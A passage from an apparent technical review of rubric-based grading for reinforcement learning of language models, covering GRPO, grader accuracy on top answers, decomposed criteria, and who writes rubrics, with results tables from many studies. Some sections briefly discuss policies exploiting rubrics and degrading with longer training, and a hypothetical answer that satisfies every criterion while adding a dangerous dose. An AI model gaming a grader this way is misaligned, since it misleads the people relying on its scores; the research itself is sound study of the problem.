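Training can also stop improving the policy when the scores no longer favour better answers, possibly because the grader cannot tell the remaining answers apart. In the simplest case, all the answers in a group tie and GRPO has no signal. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) try to solve this in *VeriGate* by scoring the individual steps of an answer. If the grader makes random errors, equally good answers will still get different scores by chance. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns even small chance differences into full-sized advantages, so the policy keeps changing in random directions.

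Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known result to describe what happens to answers with equal rewards. If training with a KL penalty reaches its exact optimum, the probability of an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Two answers with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so their relative odds never change. Suppose that one in five of the starting model's full-credit answers about acidosis also tells the doctor to repeat the blood tests. If the rubric does not mention repeat tests, the share is still one in five after training, even if full-credit answers have become far more common.

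Actual training departs from this result because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so a reward on one prompt can affect the others. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on multiplication with a grader that accepted one wrong answer per prompt. When the grader accepted a particular wrong answer on only one prompt in 64, that answer mostly disappeared. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, that answer persisted or spread, although the grader's overall error rate was the same. Good habits could presumably spread in the same way. If the rubrics for other medical prompts reward repeat blood tests, the policy may start recommending them for acidosis too, which would improve its answer even though the grader doesn't reward them on that prompt.

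If every answer the policy writes meets all the rubric's criteria, even a perfect grader gives them all full marks, and training has no differences in reward to learn from. This limit comes from the rubric's author, so only a more demanding rubric can restore those differences.

Learning also stops if the policy never writes a better answer, and is very slow if better answers are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is right, about 98% of groups of 16 answers contain no right answer. A rubric can help by giving partial credit, because the policy may reach a complete answer in steps even if it never writes one at the start. Progress on other prompts may also help, but the equation from Rad and colleagues leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately.

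### Why accuracy among the best answers matters most

As a policy improves, the grader increasingly has to choose between good answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best answers therefore do most of the damage. They measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting model's answers, so a quality of 0.9 means that it is better than 90% of them. A function $g$ converts true quality into the grader's score. It can put the answers in the wrong order, but the scores must be spread evenly from 0 to 1. After training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the average true quality of the policy's answers is

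$$\frac{\int_0^1 g^{-1}(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $g^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with score $u$. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives high scores far more influence than low ones. With $\beta=0.05$, the top-scoring tenth of the starting model's answers supplies 86% of the trained policy's answers, and the bottom-scoring half supplies almost none.

Two graders can score the same on standard measures of grading accuracy but lead to trained policies of very different quality. For example, if a grader ranks only the worse half of the answers in reverse order, the trained policy's average quality is 0.95, the same as with a perfect grader. If it reverses only the better half, the average is 0.55, barely above the starting model's 0.50.

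Zhang and colleagues calculate that once training has moved the policy a moderate distance from its start, it can come close to the best possible result with a grader that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly. Ranking the top 40% correctly is enough for a nearly optimal result even in the worst case. A grader that is wrong about the best answers can look adequate early in training, but the policy gets worse as training continues.

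The calculation assumes that a score depends only on an answer's quality, so it leaves out errors caused by a misleading style. It also assumes that answers of different quality never tie, but such ties are common with rubrics because a great answer and an excellent one may meet all the same criteria.

Zhang and colleagues tried to break such ties by improving the rubrics. The starting model rarely writes excellent answers, so they collected answers from stronger models and refined each rubric in four steps.

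1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. The current rubric scores the collected answers, and the best two form a pair.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the pair and turns the differences into new or sharper criteria.
4. The second and third steps repeat with the improved rubric.

In one medical case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The refined rubric included a criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer met it.

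The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. For the medical prompts, they compared rubrics refined with "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a diverse set from several strong models. The win rate below is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. The accuracy columns come from a separate test and show how often the answer with the higher rubric score in a pair was also the one GPT-4.1 preferred, with ties counted as errors.

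| Rubric | Accuracy on stronger answers | Accuracy on weaker answers | Medical win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Refining the rubric with one great pair instead of one good pair made it more accurate on stronger answers and slightly less accurate on weaker ones, and produced a better policy. This fits the theory. The last two rows fit it less well, since the diverse pairs gave the best policy but slightly lower accuracy on stronger answers. Diverse examples may make a rubric harder to exploit in ways that a test on fixed pairs does not measure.

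The win rate in finance rose similarly, from 37.2% with the first rubrics to 49.6% with the most refined. Better rubrics also let training run longer before it did harm. In longer runs, policies trained with the first rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined on both the win rate and the expert benchmarks. Policies trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer but eventually declined too.

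GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so part of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because physicians wrote those criteria. GPT-4.1-mini was the grader throughout, so better rubrics raised the level the policy could reach with the same grader. But the refined rubrics also contained medical knowledge from stronger models' answers, so the experiments cannot separate the benefit of finer distinctions from that of the added knowledge.

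## Does splitting quality into criteria make grading easier?

Ordinary rubrics, like the refined ones in *Chasing the Tail*, both divide quality into criteria and add knowledge that the grader may lack. People who hope that a weak grader can train a strong policy often rely on the division into criteria, because a model that cannot judge a whole answer may still be able to judge it one criterion at a time.

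### The argument for criteria

To give an answer a single score, a grader has to know what a good answer contains, decide how much each part matters, and check which parts the answer has. A rubric's author does the first two jobs in advance, so the grader only has to check. In the acidosis case, the grader no longer has to know the safe dose or decide whether a wrong dose outweighs a clear calculation.

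*Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, argues that combining many aspects of quality into one number takes a strong grader, while judging a single criterion is simpler. *SESSE* (2026), a method for comparing pairs of answers, describes the idea as "breaking one hard judgment into many easy ones". Gunjal and colleagues apply it to writing rubrics by requiring that a person or a model be able to judge each item "without requiring external context or domain-specific knowledge".

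If rubrics made grading easier in this way, the grader's own ability to answer questions would hardly limit the model being trained. Rubrics should then help weak graders the most, and a layperson with a rubric should be able to grade about as well as a doctor.

### Does a rubric help small graders most?

Gunjal and colleagues tested graders of several sizes on pairs of HealthBench answers. One answer in each pair was an ideal answer that clinicians had approved. OpenAI's o3 wrote the other by making the first worse, for example by removing a safety warning or adding outdated advice. People then checked that the new version was worse, which left 3,027 pairs. Each grader scored both answers from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric, and was right if it gave the better answer the higher score.

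The rubric improved accuracy at every grader size. Smaller graders gained the most, which narrowed the gap with larger ones. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer helped less, but were still better than no rubric.

This test compares pairs of answers in which one is a damaged copy of the other, whereas a policy's own answers may differ in subtler ways or all share the same mistake. The rubric's author may also have used the better answer as the reference, in which case the rubric partly described the answer that was supposed to win. Ties counted as errors, so a rubric could also help just by leading the grader to give unequal scores.

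A second experiment tests more directly what a weak grader can train. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts four times, each time with a different grader. The table shows the policies' final scores.

| Grader | Without a rubric | With a rubric | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
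| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |

The smallest grader gained the most from a rubric, moving from last place to second. Although it was about the same size as the policy, with a rubric it trained a policy only 1.2 points below the one that GPT-4o-mini trained. But the gains do not follow size consistently. The 14B grader gained almost nothing, and with a rubric it trained a worse policy than the 7B grader did. The results suggest that a small grader with a rubric can be useful, but they are weaker evidence that gains shrink steadily as graders grow.

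### Having the rubric and splitting the verdict

In both experiments, the graders with a rubric still gave one overall score. The experiments therefore show the benefit of giving graders a rubric, but not whether judging each criterion separately helps.

Another comparison by Gunjal and colleagues suggests that most of the benefit comes from giving the grader more information. They trained policies on HealthBench prompts with a grader that gave a single score in every case. The policy reached 23.9% when the grader was given only the prompt and the answer, 31.7% when it was also given a reference answer, and 35.9% when it was given a rubric that a model had written from the reference. About two thirds of the 12-point gain thus came with the reference answer alone. Turning the reference into criteria presumably accounts for much of the rest, although the model that wrote the rubric may also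 have added information that wasn't in the reference.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results in the main experiments with a single overall score, so splitting the verdict into criteria brought no further gain. They also trained a policy using the same general criteria for every question, such as being concise and free of factual errors. These criteria split the verdict without adding knowledge about the prompt, and the policy did worse than those trained with prompt-specific rubrics.

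Weighting the criteria in advance doesn't seem to help much either. When the researchers removed the labels that mark criteria as essential, important or optional, the policy scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle, which may be why the single score did better. A grader giving one score can mark an otherwise good answer very low for recommending a fatal dose, while a weighted sum only subtracts the points for that item.

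Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, roughly test whether splitting quality into criteria helps when the criteria add no outside expertise. They trained one policy on scores o3-mini gave directly, and another on rubrics that o3-mini wrote and GPT-4.1-mini applied. On expert questions in science and mathematics, the first policy scored 36.7% and the second 37.1%. On general questions, both scored 58.8%. Training with human-written rubrics raised the scores to 39.2% on expert questions and 61.0% on general ones. The comparison is rough because the grader changed along with the method, but o3-mini's rubrics worked little better than its direct scores, while human-written rubrics helped more.

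A cleaner test gives the grader the same information each time and changes only how it divides the work. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, showed graders a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference fully supported the candidate. Candidates that left out part of the reference counted as only partly supported. The graders worked in one of three ways:

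- They made one overall judgement.
- They listed the candidate's claims and checked each against the reference.
- They listed the reference's claims and checked whether the candidate covered each one, much as a grader does with a rubric.

The table shows accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers each. Half of the candidates covered all of the correct answers, and the rest covered only about half.

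| Grader | Overall judgement | Candidate's claims | Reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

Splitting the reference helped every grader, especially the two weaker ones. But every grader did worse when the candidate answer was split, because a grader can confirm each claim in an answer without noticing what it leaves out. So splitting can help even when it adds no information, if the parts match what the grader is supposed to measure.

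The test's design favours this result, since checking the reference's claims is almost exactly how Zhang defined a complete answer. When Zhang labelled 60 examples by hand using a looser standard, splitting the candidate answer did better than an overall judgement. On a set of common misconceptions, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, all the methods were at least 93% accurate.

### How well do graders match experts on single criteria?

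HealthBench allows a grader to be compared directly with physicians. It contains 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer meets a criterion, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). As a grader, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against these verdicts. Macro F1 weights met and unmet criteria equally, which matters because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A grader that accepted everything would agree with 77% of the verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

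GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. This is a modest standard, because physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases even when applying the same criterion. The comparison also covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share, such as asking for missing context or referring an emergency. These require more judgement than a specific one such as "recommends about 150 mEq".

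Physicians can still disagree when the criteria are more specific. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their case-specific rubrics for Japan. Two physicians independently judged whether answers met the criteria, and agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement among HealthBench's physicians. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, and genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, but most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

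Newer graders have not done much better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested fast, low-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on a sample of HealthBench. The three matched the physicians' majority verdict on 70.4%, 79.6% and 76.4% of criteria, respectively. On students' chemistry answers, where each criterion checks for specific content, they matched a teaching assistant's verdicts 76% to 79% of the time. Some mismatches probably result from errors by the physicians or the teaching assistant, so these figures may understate the graders' accuracy.

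Rezaei and colleagues measured how well several language models reproduced people's grades for answers to 500 expert prompts and 500 general ones. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen criterion that people judged met above a randomly chosen one they judged unmet. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect grading gives 1. The average was 0.768 for expert prompts and 0.811 for general ones, although rubric writers for both sets had instructions to make each criterion objective, self-contained and about one thing. Part of the difference may come from length, because the models judged a whole rubric at once and expert rubrics averaged 18.0 criteria, compared with 10.4 for general ones.

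*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test of the rule that grading should need no expertise. It compared graders with experts on over 3,400 pairs of an answer and a criterion from ProfBench, a set of professional tasks in fields such as finance and physics. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Four models had kappas between 0.556 and 0.581, and GPT-5 mini, a small model, had the highest. Among these four models, a stronger grader was no better at checking criteria, as the argument for splitting would predict.

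The human results fit the argument less well. On a subset of 367 criteria, people without the relevant expertise agreed with the experts 64.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.281. GPT-5 mini agreed 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.455. If the criteria had removed the need for expertise, careful laypeople should have done much better. They may have lacked the knowledge to apply the criteria, or they may not have known how strictly the experts read them.

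When Tkachenko and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria. Most of its disagreements with the experts therefore recur, so taking a majority vote over several runs would correct few of them.

Grading can be far more accurate when the criteria are clear. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 verdicts on research reports and on records of AI agents writing software. The researchers first removed about 6% of the criteria, including some that were subjective or combined several conditions. Two groups of people then labelled every item, and the researchers settled disagreements by going back to the evidence. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on met criteria and the accuracy on unmet criteria. Guessing would score 50%.

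| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models graded about as accurately as people. For research reports, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was less than 7 points behind the best grader, which is good evidence that clear criteria can make up for much of a small model's weakness. For coding records, it was almost 18 points behind. The reports averaged about 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and the coding records about 49,000. To apply a criterion to a coding record, the grader has to find the relevant evidence scattered among tool calls, edits and failed attempts. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, was close to guessing on the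 reports even with clear criteria.

The same difficulty arises in deciding whether a grader should judge criteria one at a time. Peng and colleagues found that putting several criteria in one request had small and mixed effects for research reports. For coding records, every model they tested lost accuracy with four or five criteria per request, often by more than 10 points. Rao and Callison-Burch worked with much shorter texts and reached the same conclusions about how the graders compare whether criteria were judged separately or all at once. Judging the whole rubric at once reduced their costs by 19% to 45%. Medical answers are usually short, so this method is probably adequate for them.

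Using several different graders could correct some mistakes, but the evidence conflicts. On RuVerBench, the mistakes of three leading models overlapped by only 16% for research reports and 21% for coding. Rao and Callison-Burch found much more overlap. On HealthBench, language models repeated 44% of the most confident errors of a grader with a different design, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were independent. The overlap was even larger for criteria that people rate on a scale. The results may differ because graders interpret vague criteria in similar ways, and RuVerBench mostly leaves such criteria out.

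### Criteria that are still hard to check

Some criteria, which *QUBRIC* calls presupposing, are still hard to grade even after quality has been split up. An example is "the dose is right for this patient". One science rubric from Gunjal and colleagues requires an answer to say that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene, which is easy to check. It also requires the answer to justify this by analysing the chemical properties of the acid and the solvents, and a grader that knows little chemistry may give credit for any analysis that sounds right.

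The number of such criteria depends mostly on who writes them and what they know, which the next section covers. An author who rewrites "the dose is right" as "recommends about 150 mEq" has to decide the right dose in advance, and a grader following the new wording may reject a different dose that is also safe.

Other criteria combine several checks. In the full rubric for the acidosis case, one item requires the answer to use the patient's weight and his pH, PCO2 and HCO3 values accurately. An answer that uses only his weight meets a quarter of this item, but the verdict can only be yes or no. A strict grader gives no credit until the answer uses all four values, so the policy gets no reward for adding a second or third. A lenient grader gives full credit for the weight alone, so the policy gets no further reward from this item for adding the others.

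Leniency of this kind is common. Peng and colleagues found that leading models made two main types of grading mistake. They accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, or they added requirements that the criterion did not contain. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first type, but rubric writers often fail to do it. In the Japanese version of HealthBench, physicians flagged 6.4% of the criteria that a specialist had already approved. Compound requirements were a common reason, according to Hisada and colleagues.

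Conditional criteria can cause the second type of mistake. The acidosis rubric penalises answers that fail to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection "if only the full calculated bicarbonate amount is administered". An answer that recommends 150 mEq does not meet this condition, so it should not lose the point, but a grader that overlooks the condition might penalise it anyway. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often made this mistake with coding records, treating conditions that did not apply as requirements.

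Separate verdicts at least make such problems easier to find. In one test in *Autorubric*, a grader caught 70% of cases of excessive brevity but only 14% of cases of verbosity. A single overall score would have hidden this difference, but the grader's weakness on verbosity would still affect training. A developer who sees the weakness can rewrite the verbosity criterion, use a different grader for it or drop it.

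### When good parts make a bad whole

An answer can meet every criterion and still be bad. Suppose an answer about acidosis applies the formula, recommends 150 mEq over four hours, explains why a partial correction comes first and identifies the acidosis as severe. It then adds that the nurse should give the other 630 mEq straight away. A grader checking one item at a time could give it full marks, because it contains the text required for each criterion. A grader that reads the whole answer is more likely to notice the contradiction, if it understands why the first recommendation matters.

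Most failures of this kind are less dramatic. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. One answer adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, another adds an accurate but irrelevant detail about solubility in acid, and both get full marks.

Their remedy is to add criteria during training. At each step, o3-mini compares the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version and turns the differences that the rubric misses into new criteria, usually about eight per prompt. The policy trained this way scored 41.5% on expert questions, compared with 39.2% when trained on the human-written rubrics alone, and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 38.1% rather than 36.2%. The expert-question score is based on a fixed set of human-written criteria,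 so the policy did not simply learn to satisfy the new ones.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. Suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some missing from it, and that the grader judges every criterion correctly. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the update that training would make with the complete list, and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the update it makes with the actual rubric. Then

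$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert\;\le\;C\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{missing}}|w_j|$$

where $C$ depends on the policy but not on the rubric. The less weight the missing criteria have, the closer training comes to the ideal update.

The proof assumes that quality is a sum of separate parts, but in the contradictory answer about acidosis, the extra 630 mEq cancels the value of the correct recommendation. A rubric author could add a criterion against exceeding 150 mEq in the first four hours, but only after thinking of that mistake or seeing the policy make it. To catch mistakes that nobody has anticipated, the grader still needs some ability to judge the answer as a whole.

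## Whose knowledge does a rubric carry?

The criterion "recommends about 150 mEq" narrows the grader's task and also gives it the correct dose, so a weak grader can check for facts it could not have supplied itself. The policy never sees the rubric and has to answer from the question alone. If it ends up better than its grader, it may only have learned what the rubric's author knew or took from a reference answer or document.

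Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, describe the arrangement as

$$y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\qquad r=J(x,g,y,R)$$

The policy $\pi$ writes an answer $y$ from the question $x$. The grader $J$ computes the reward $r$ from the question, the answer, the rubric $R$ and hidden material $g$, such as a source document. The grader has been compared to an examiner with an answer key.

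A reward can only strengthen answers that the policy already produces. If 30% of its answers about the acidosis patient recommend 150 mEq, training can raise that share to nearly 100%. The policy has then learned the dose from the rubric's author, through a grader that may not have given that dose without the rubric. Its answers about a different patient depend on whether it also learned the reason for the dose.

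### Questions the grader cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a grader that cannot answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200, and human experts marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as graders. In one test, they had to pick the correct answer from a pair in which only one was correct.

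The table shows Cohen's kappa between three of the graders and the experts, split by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself.

| Grader | Grader's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
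| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

With a human reference, GPT-4o graded answers to questions it had gotten wrong almost as well as answers to questions it had gotten right. Without one, it did much worse on the questions it had gotten wrong, and even worse when it used its own wrong answer as the reference.

Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a question and grading answers to it, after correcting for whether the graded answer was right. The link is strong here, even though using pairs addresses the same concern, since leniency doesn't help a grader when every pair contains one wrong answer. The questions may explain the difference, because many of them need a calculation, and a grader that makes a mistake in it may prefer an answer with the same mistake.

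The reference has to be correct, but a person does not have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the graders' overall kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with a human reference and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own correct answer. When the researchers altered the human references to make them wrong, kappa fell to 0.21. In the existing benchmark, 15 of the 40 reference answers written by GPT-4 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

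These questions have one clear answer, and the reference states it in full. A medical rubric usually gives the grader less information, because many medical questions have several acceptable answers and the rubric's author may list only one.

### Expert answers, references and rubrics

In their HealthBench experiment, Gunjal and colleagues also tried ways of using expert knowledge other than giving the grader a reference answer or a rubric. They trained the policy on about 3,500 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. One version imitated expert answers, and the rest learned from a grader's scores.

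| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader with no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Grader with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Grader with a model's rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Grader with a physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| Grader with a model's rubric, written from a reference | 35.9% |

The model scored 15.5 points higher when expert material was used in a rubric than when it was used as text to imitate. One likely reason is that a small model can copy an expert's style without acquiring the knowledge behind it. Rubric training instead lets the model answer in its own way and rewards its better attempts. HealthBench may also favour rubric training, because it awards points for each criterion an answer meets, and a short expert answer can be good without meeting many of them.

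The comparison includes a model that imitated the experts' answers but not the answers themselves, so we can't conclude that the policy outdid the experts. Even the best policy earned only about 36% of the available credit, so it was far from meeting the physicians' criteria.

The physicians' rubrics and the rubrics a model wrote from reference answers did about equally well. A difference of 1 point means little, because very similar rubrics scored 37.2% instead of 35.9% in another experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. The similar performance of the two kinds of rubric suggests that a model can turn a good reference answer into criteria, but someone still has to supply the reference, which added about 4 points.

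The rubrics that o3-mini wrote without a reference are harder to explain, because they beat the grader with no rubric by 8 points although nobody had supplied any expert knowledge. o3-mini may have more medical knowledge than the grader, GPT-4o-mini. But when Gunjal and colleagues tried other models as rubric writers, rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct trained a policy to 31.9%, compared with 32.4% for o3-mini and 34.2% for GPT-4o, the best in the same comparison. Rubrics from a model no larger than the policy therefore provided nearly all of the benefit.

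Superior medical knowledge cannot explain the gain. More likely, the criteria prompted the grader to check for things it could recognise but would not have looked for, such as whether the answer asks for missing information. Training on any sensible list of criteria may also raise scores on a test graded against criteria. GPT-4o-mini scored the test as well, so part of the gain could reflect its leniency.

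### A grader with a hidden document

Bhattarai and colleagues gave the grader more outside knowledge by showing it a source document. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, read about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and wrote questions about them, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered each question without the document. GPT-OSS-20B then graded the answers using the document and the rubric. This saves money because the expensive model writes each rubric once and the cheaper one grades 32 answers per question.

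After training, the policy earned 71.7% of the available credit on held-out questions, up from 26.1%. A version trained to imitate answers based on the same collection reached only 41.8%. The trained policy also scored close to GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote the rubrics and is about 15 times larger.

The policy had never received a reward on the held-out questions, so it probably did not learn most of the relevant facts from their rubrics. It may have learned to use facts it already knew, write precisely, mention limitations and cover every part of a question. Bhattarai and colleagues also expect that what carries over to new tasks will be "behavioral rather than factual".

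They tested this on four benchmarks unrelated to the documents. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K (school mathematics), from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH (competition problems) and from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main set of GPQA (graduate-level science). On the harder GPQA-Diamond, it rose from 24.2% to 32.3%, or 16 more correct answers out of 198. GPQA questions have four options, so the original model did no better than guessing. Some of the improvement could come from getting better at multiple-choice questions rather than at science.

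The benchmarks are better evidence of real improvement than the 71.7% because they have answer keys. GPT-OSS-20B gave both the rewards and the held-out scores, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not check its grades against those of people or other models. All the results come from a single training run. The policy nearly matched the model that wrote the rubrics on that model's own criteria, as graded by a smaller model from the same family. This is a weaker result than matching it on the quality of the science.

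### When models write their own rubrics

The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to write rubrics. If the strongest model writes its own rubrics without a reference or document, they can only contain what it already knows. They might still help if the model knows what a good answer needs but fails to use that knowledge when grading.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,147 pairs of answers that people had already compared. The researchers favoured pairs in which the worse answer looks better, for example because it is longer or sounds more confident. For each prompt, two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria that had a consensus. Language models then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written, or with the human rubric. The table shows how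 often four of these models agreed with people's choices.

| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven models in the comparison did 22 to 28 points better with the human rubric than with their own, so they were much better at applying criteria than at coming up with them. The source of the criteria also mattered more than the strength of the grader, since GPT-4o-mini with human rubrics easily beat Gemini 3 Pro with its own.

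The model-written rubrics often went wrong on priorities rather than facts. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed a rate of 3% scored higher. The model could presumably have explained that savings depend on the interest rate, but it did not include a criterion for this.

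Five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched no human one. Sampling more rubrics did not help GPT-4o-mini, which was right 48.0% of the time with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, increasing the number of human criteria from two to eight raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash from 75.4% to 85.3%.

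The pairs were difficult by design, so the deficit is probably smaller on ordinary answers. People also chose the better answers as well as writing the human rubrics, which may have helped those rubrics agree with the choices. In the HealthBench experiments, the policy scored about 4 points lower with rubrics written without a reference than with rubrics written from one.

### Judging an answer and defining all the right ones

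A model may write poor criteria even when it understands the task, because judging one answer is easier than describing every acceptable answer in advance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, using tasks where a computer can check the result. In one task, a model saw a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "has at least eight letters". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit. The researchers scored both methods with F1, which is high only if the model includes most of the right words and few wrong ones.

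Qwen2.5-3B had an F1 of 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing, and the 72B version had 0.77 and 0.48. When three of the models wrote each rule as a short program instead, the program's selections had an F1 of at least 0.98. The models therefore understood the rules but had difficulty working out everything a rule covers in one attempt.

Writing tests for code is closer to writing a rubric. The models read a description of a programming task and wrote tests that any correct program should pass. When run on programs already known to be correct or wrong, the tests rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong ones but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. When the same models judged the programs directly, their F1 scores were 0.74 to 0.90. Of one model's 164 sets of tests, 70% ran properly but required wrong outputs. A rubric fails in the same way if it accepts only one of several safe doses.

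Omissions are hard to find by review. When the researchers planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Training on model-written answer keys also lowered accuracy, by 1.9 percentage points on a task with a complete correct key and by 18.5 points on a synonym task, where the dictionary used as the standard is incomplete.

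The main experiments did not let the models reason before writing. Reasoning almost closed GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing on the word lists. On programming tests, it reduced Claude Opus 4.8's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1.

Using outside knowledge was a more dependable remedy. Only 21% of the test sets written by Qwen2.5-14B accepted a program known to be correct. After the researchers ran that program and replaced the wrong expected outputs with its actual ones, 69% were usable, and they still caught about 95% of wrong programs. The model had chosen useful things to test but needed help with the expected outputs. These experiments cover answer keys and programming tests, so they only suggest how well models would write criteria in prose.

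### Learning criteria from people's choices

Human judgement can also enter a rubric through examples of which answers people prefer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, used about 36,600 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. GPT-OSS-120B proposed criteria that would separate the two answers in each pair, which produced a shared bank of criteria. A small network then learned which criteria matter for which prompts. To compare answers $a$ and $b$ to a prompt $x$, the method calculates

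$$F(x,a,b)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,a,b)$$

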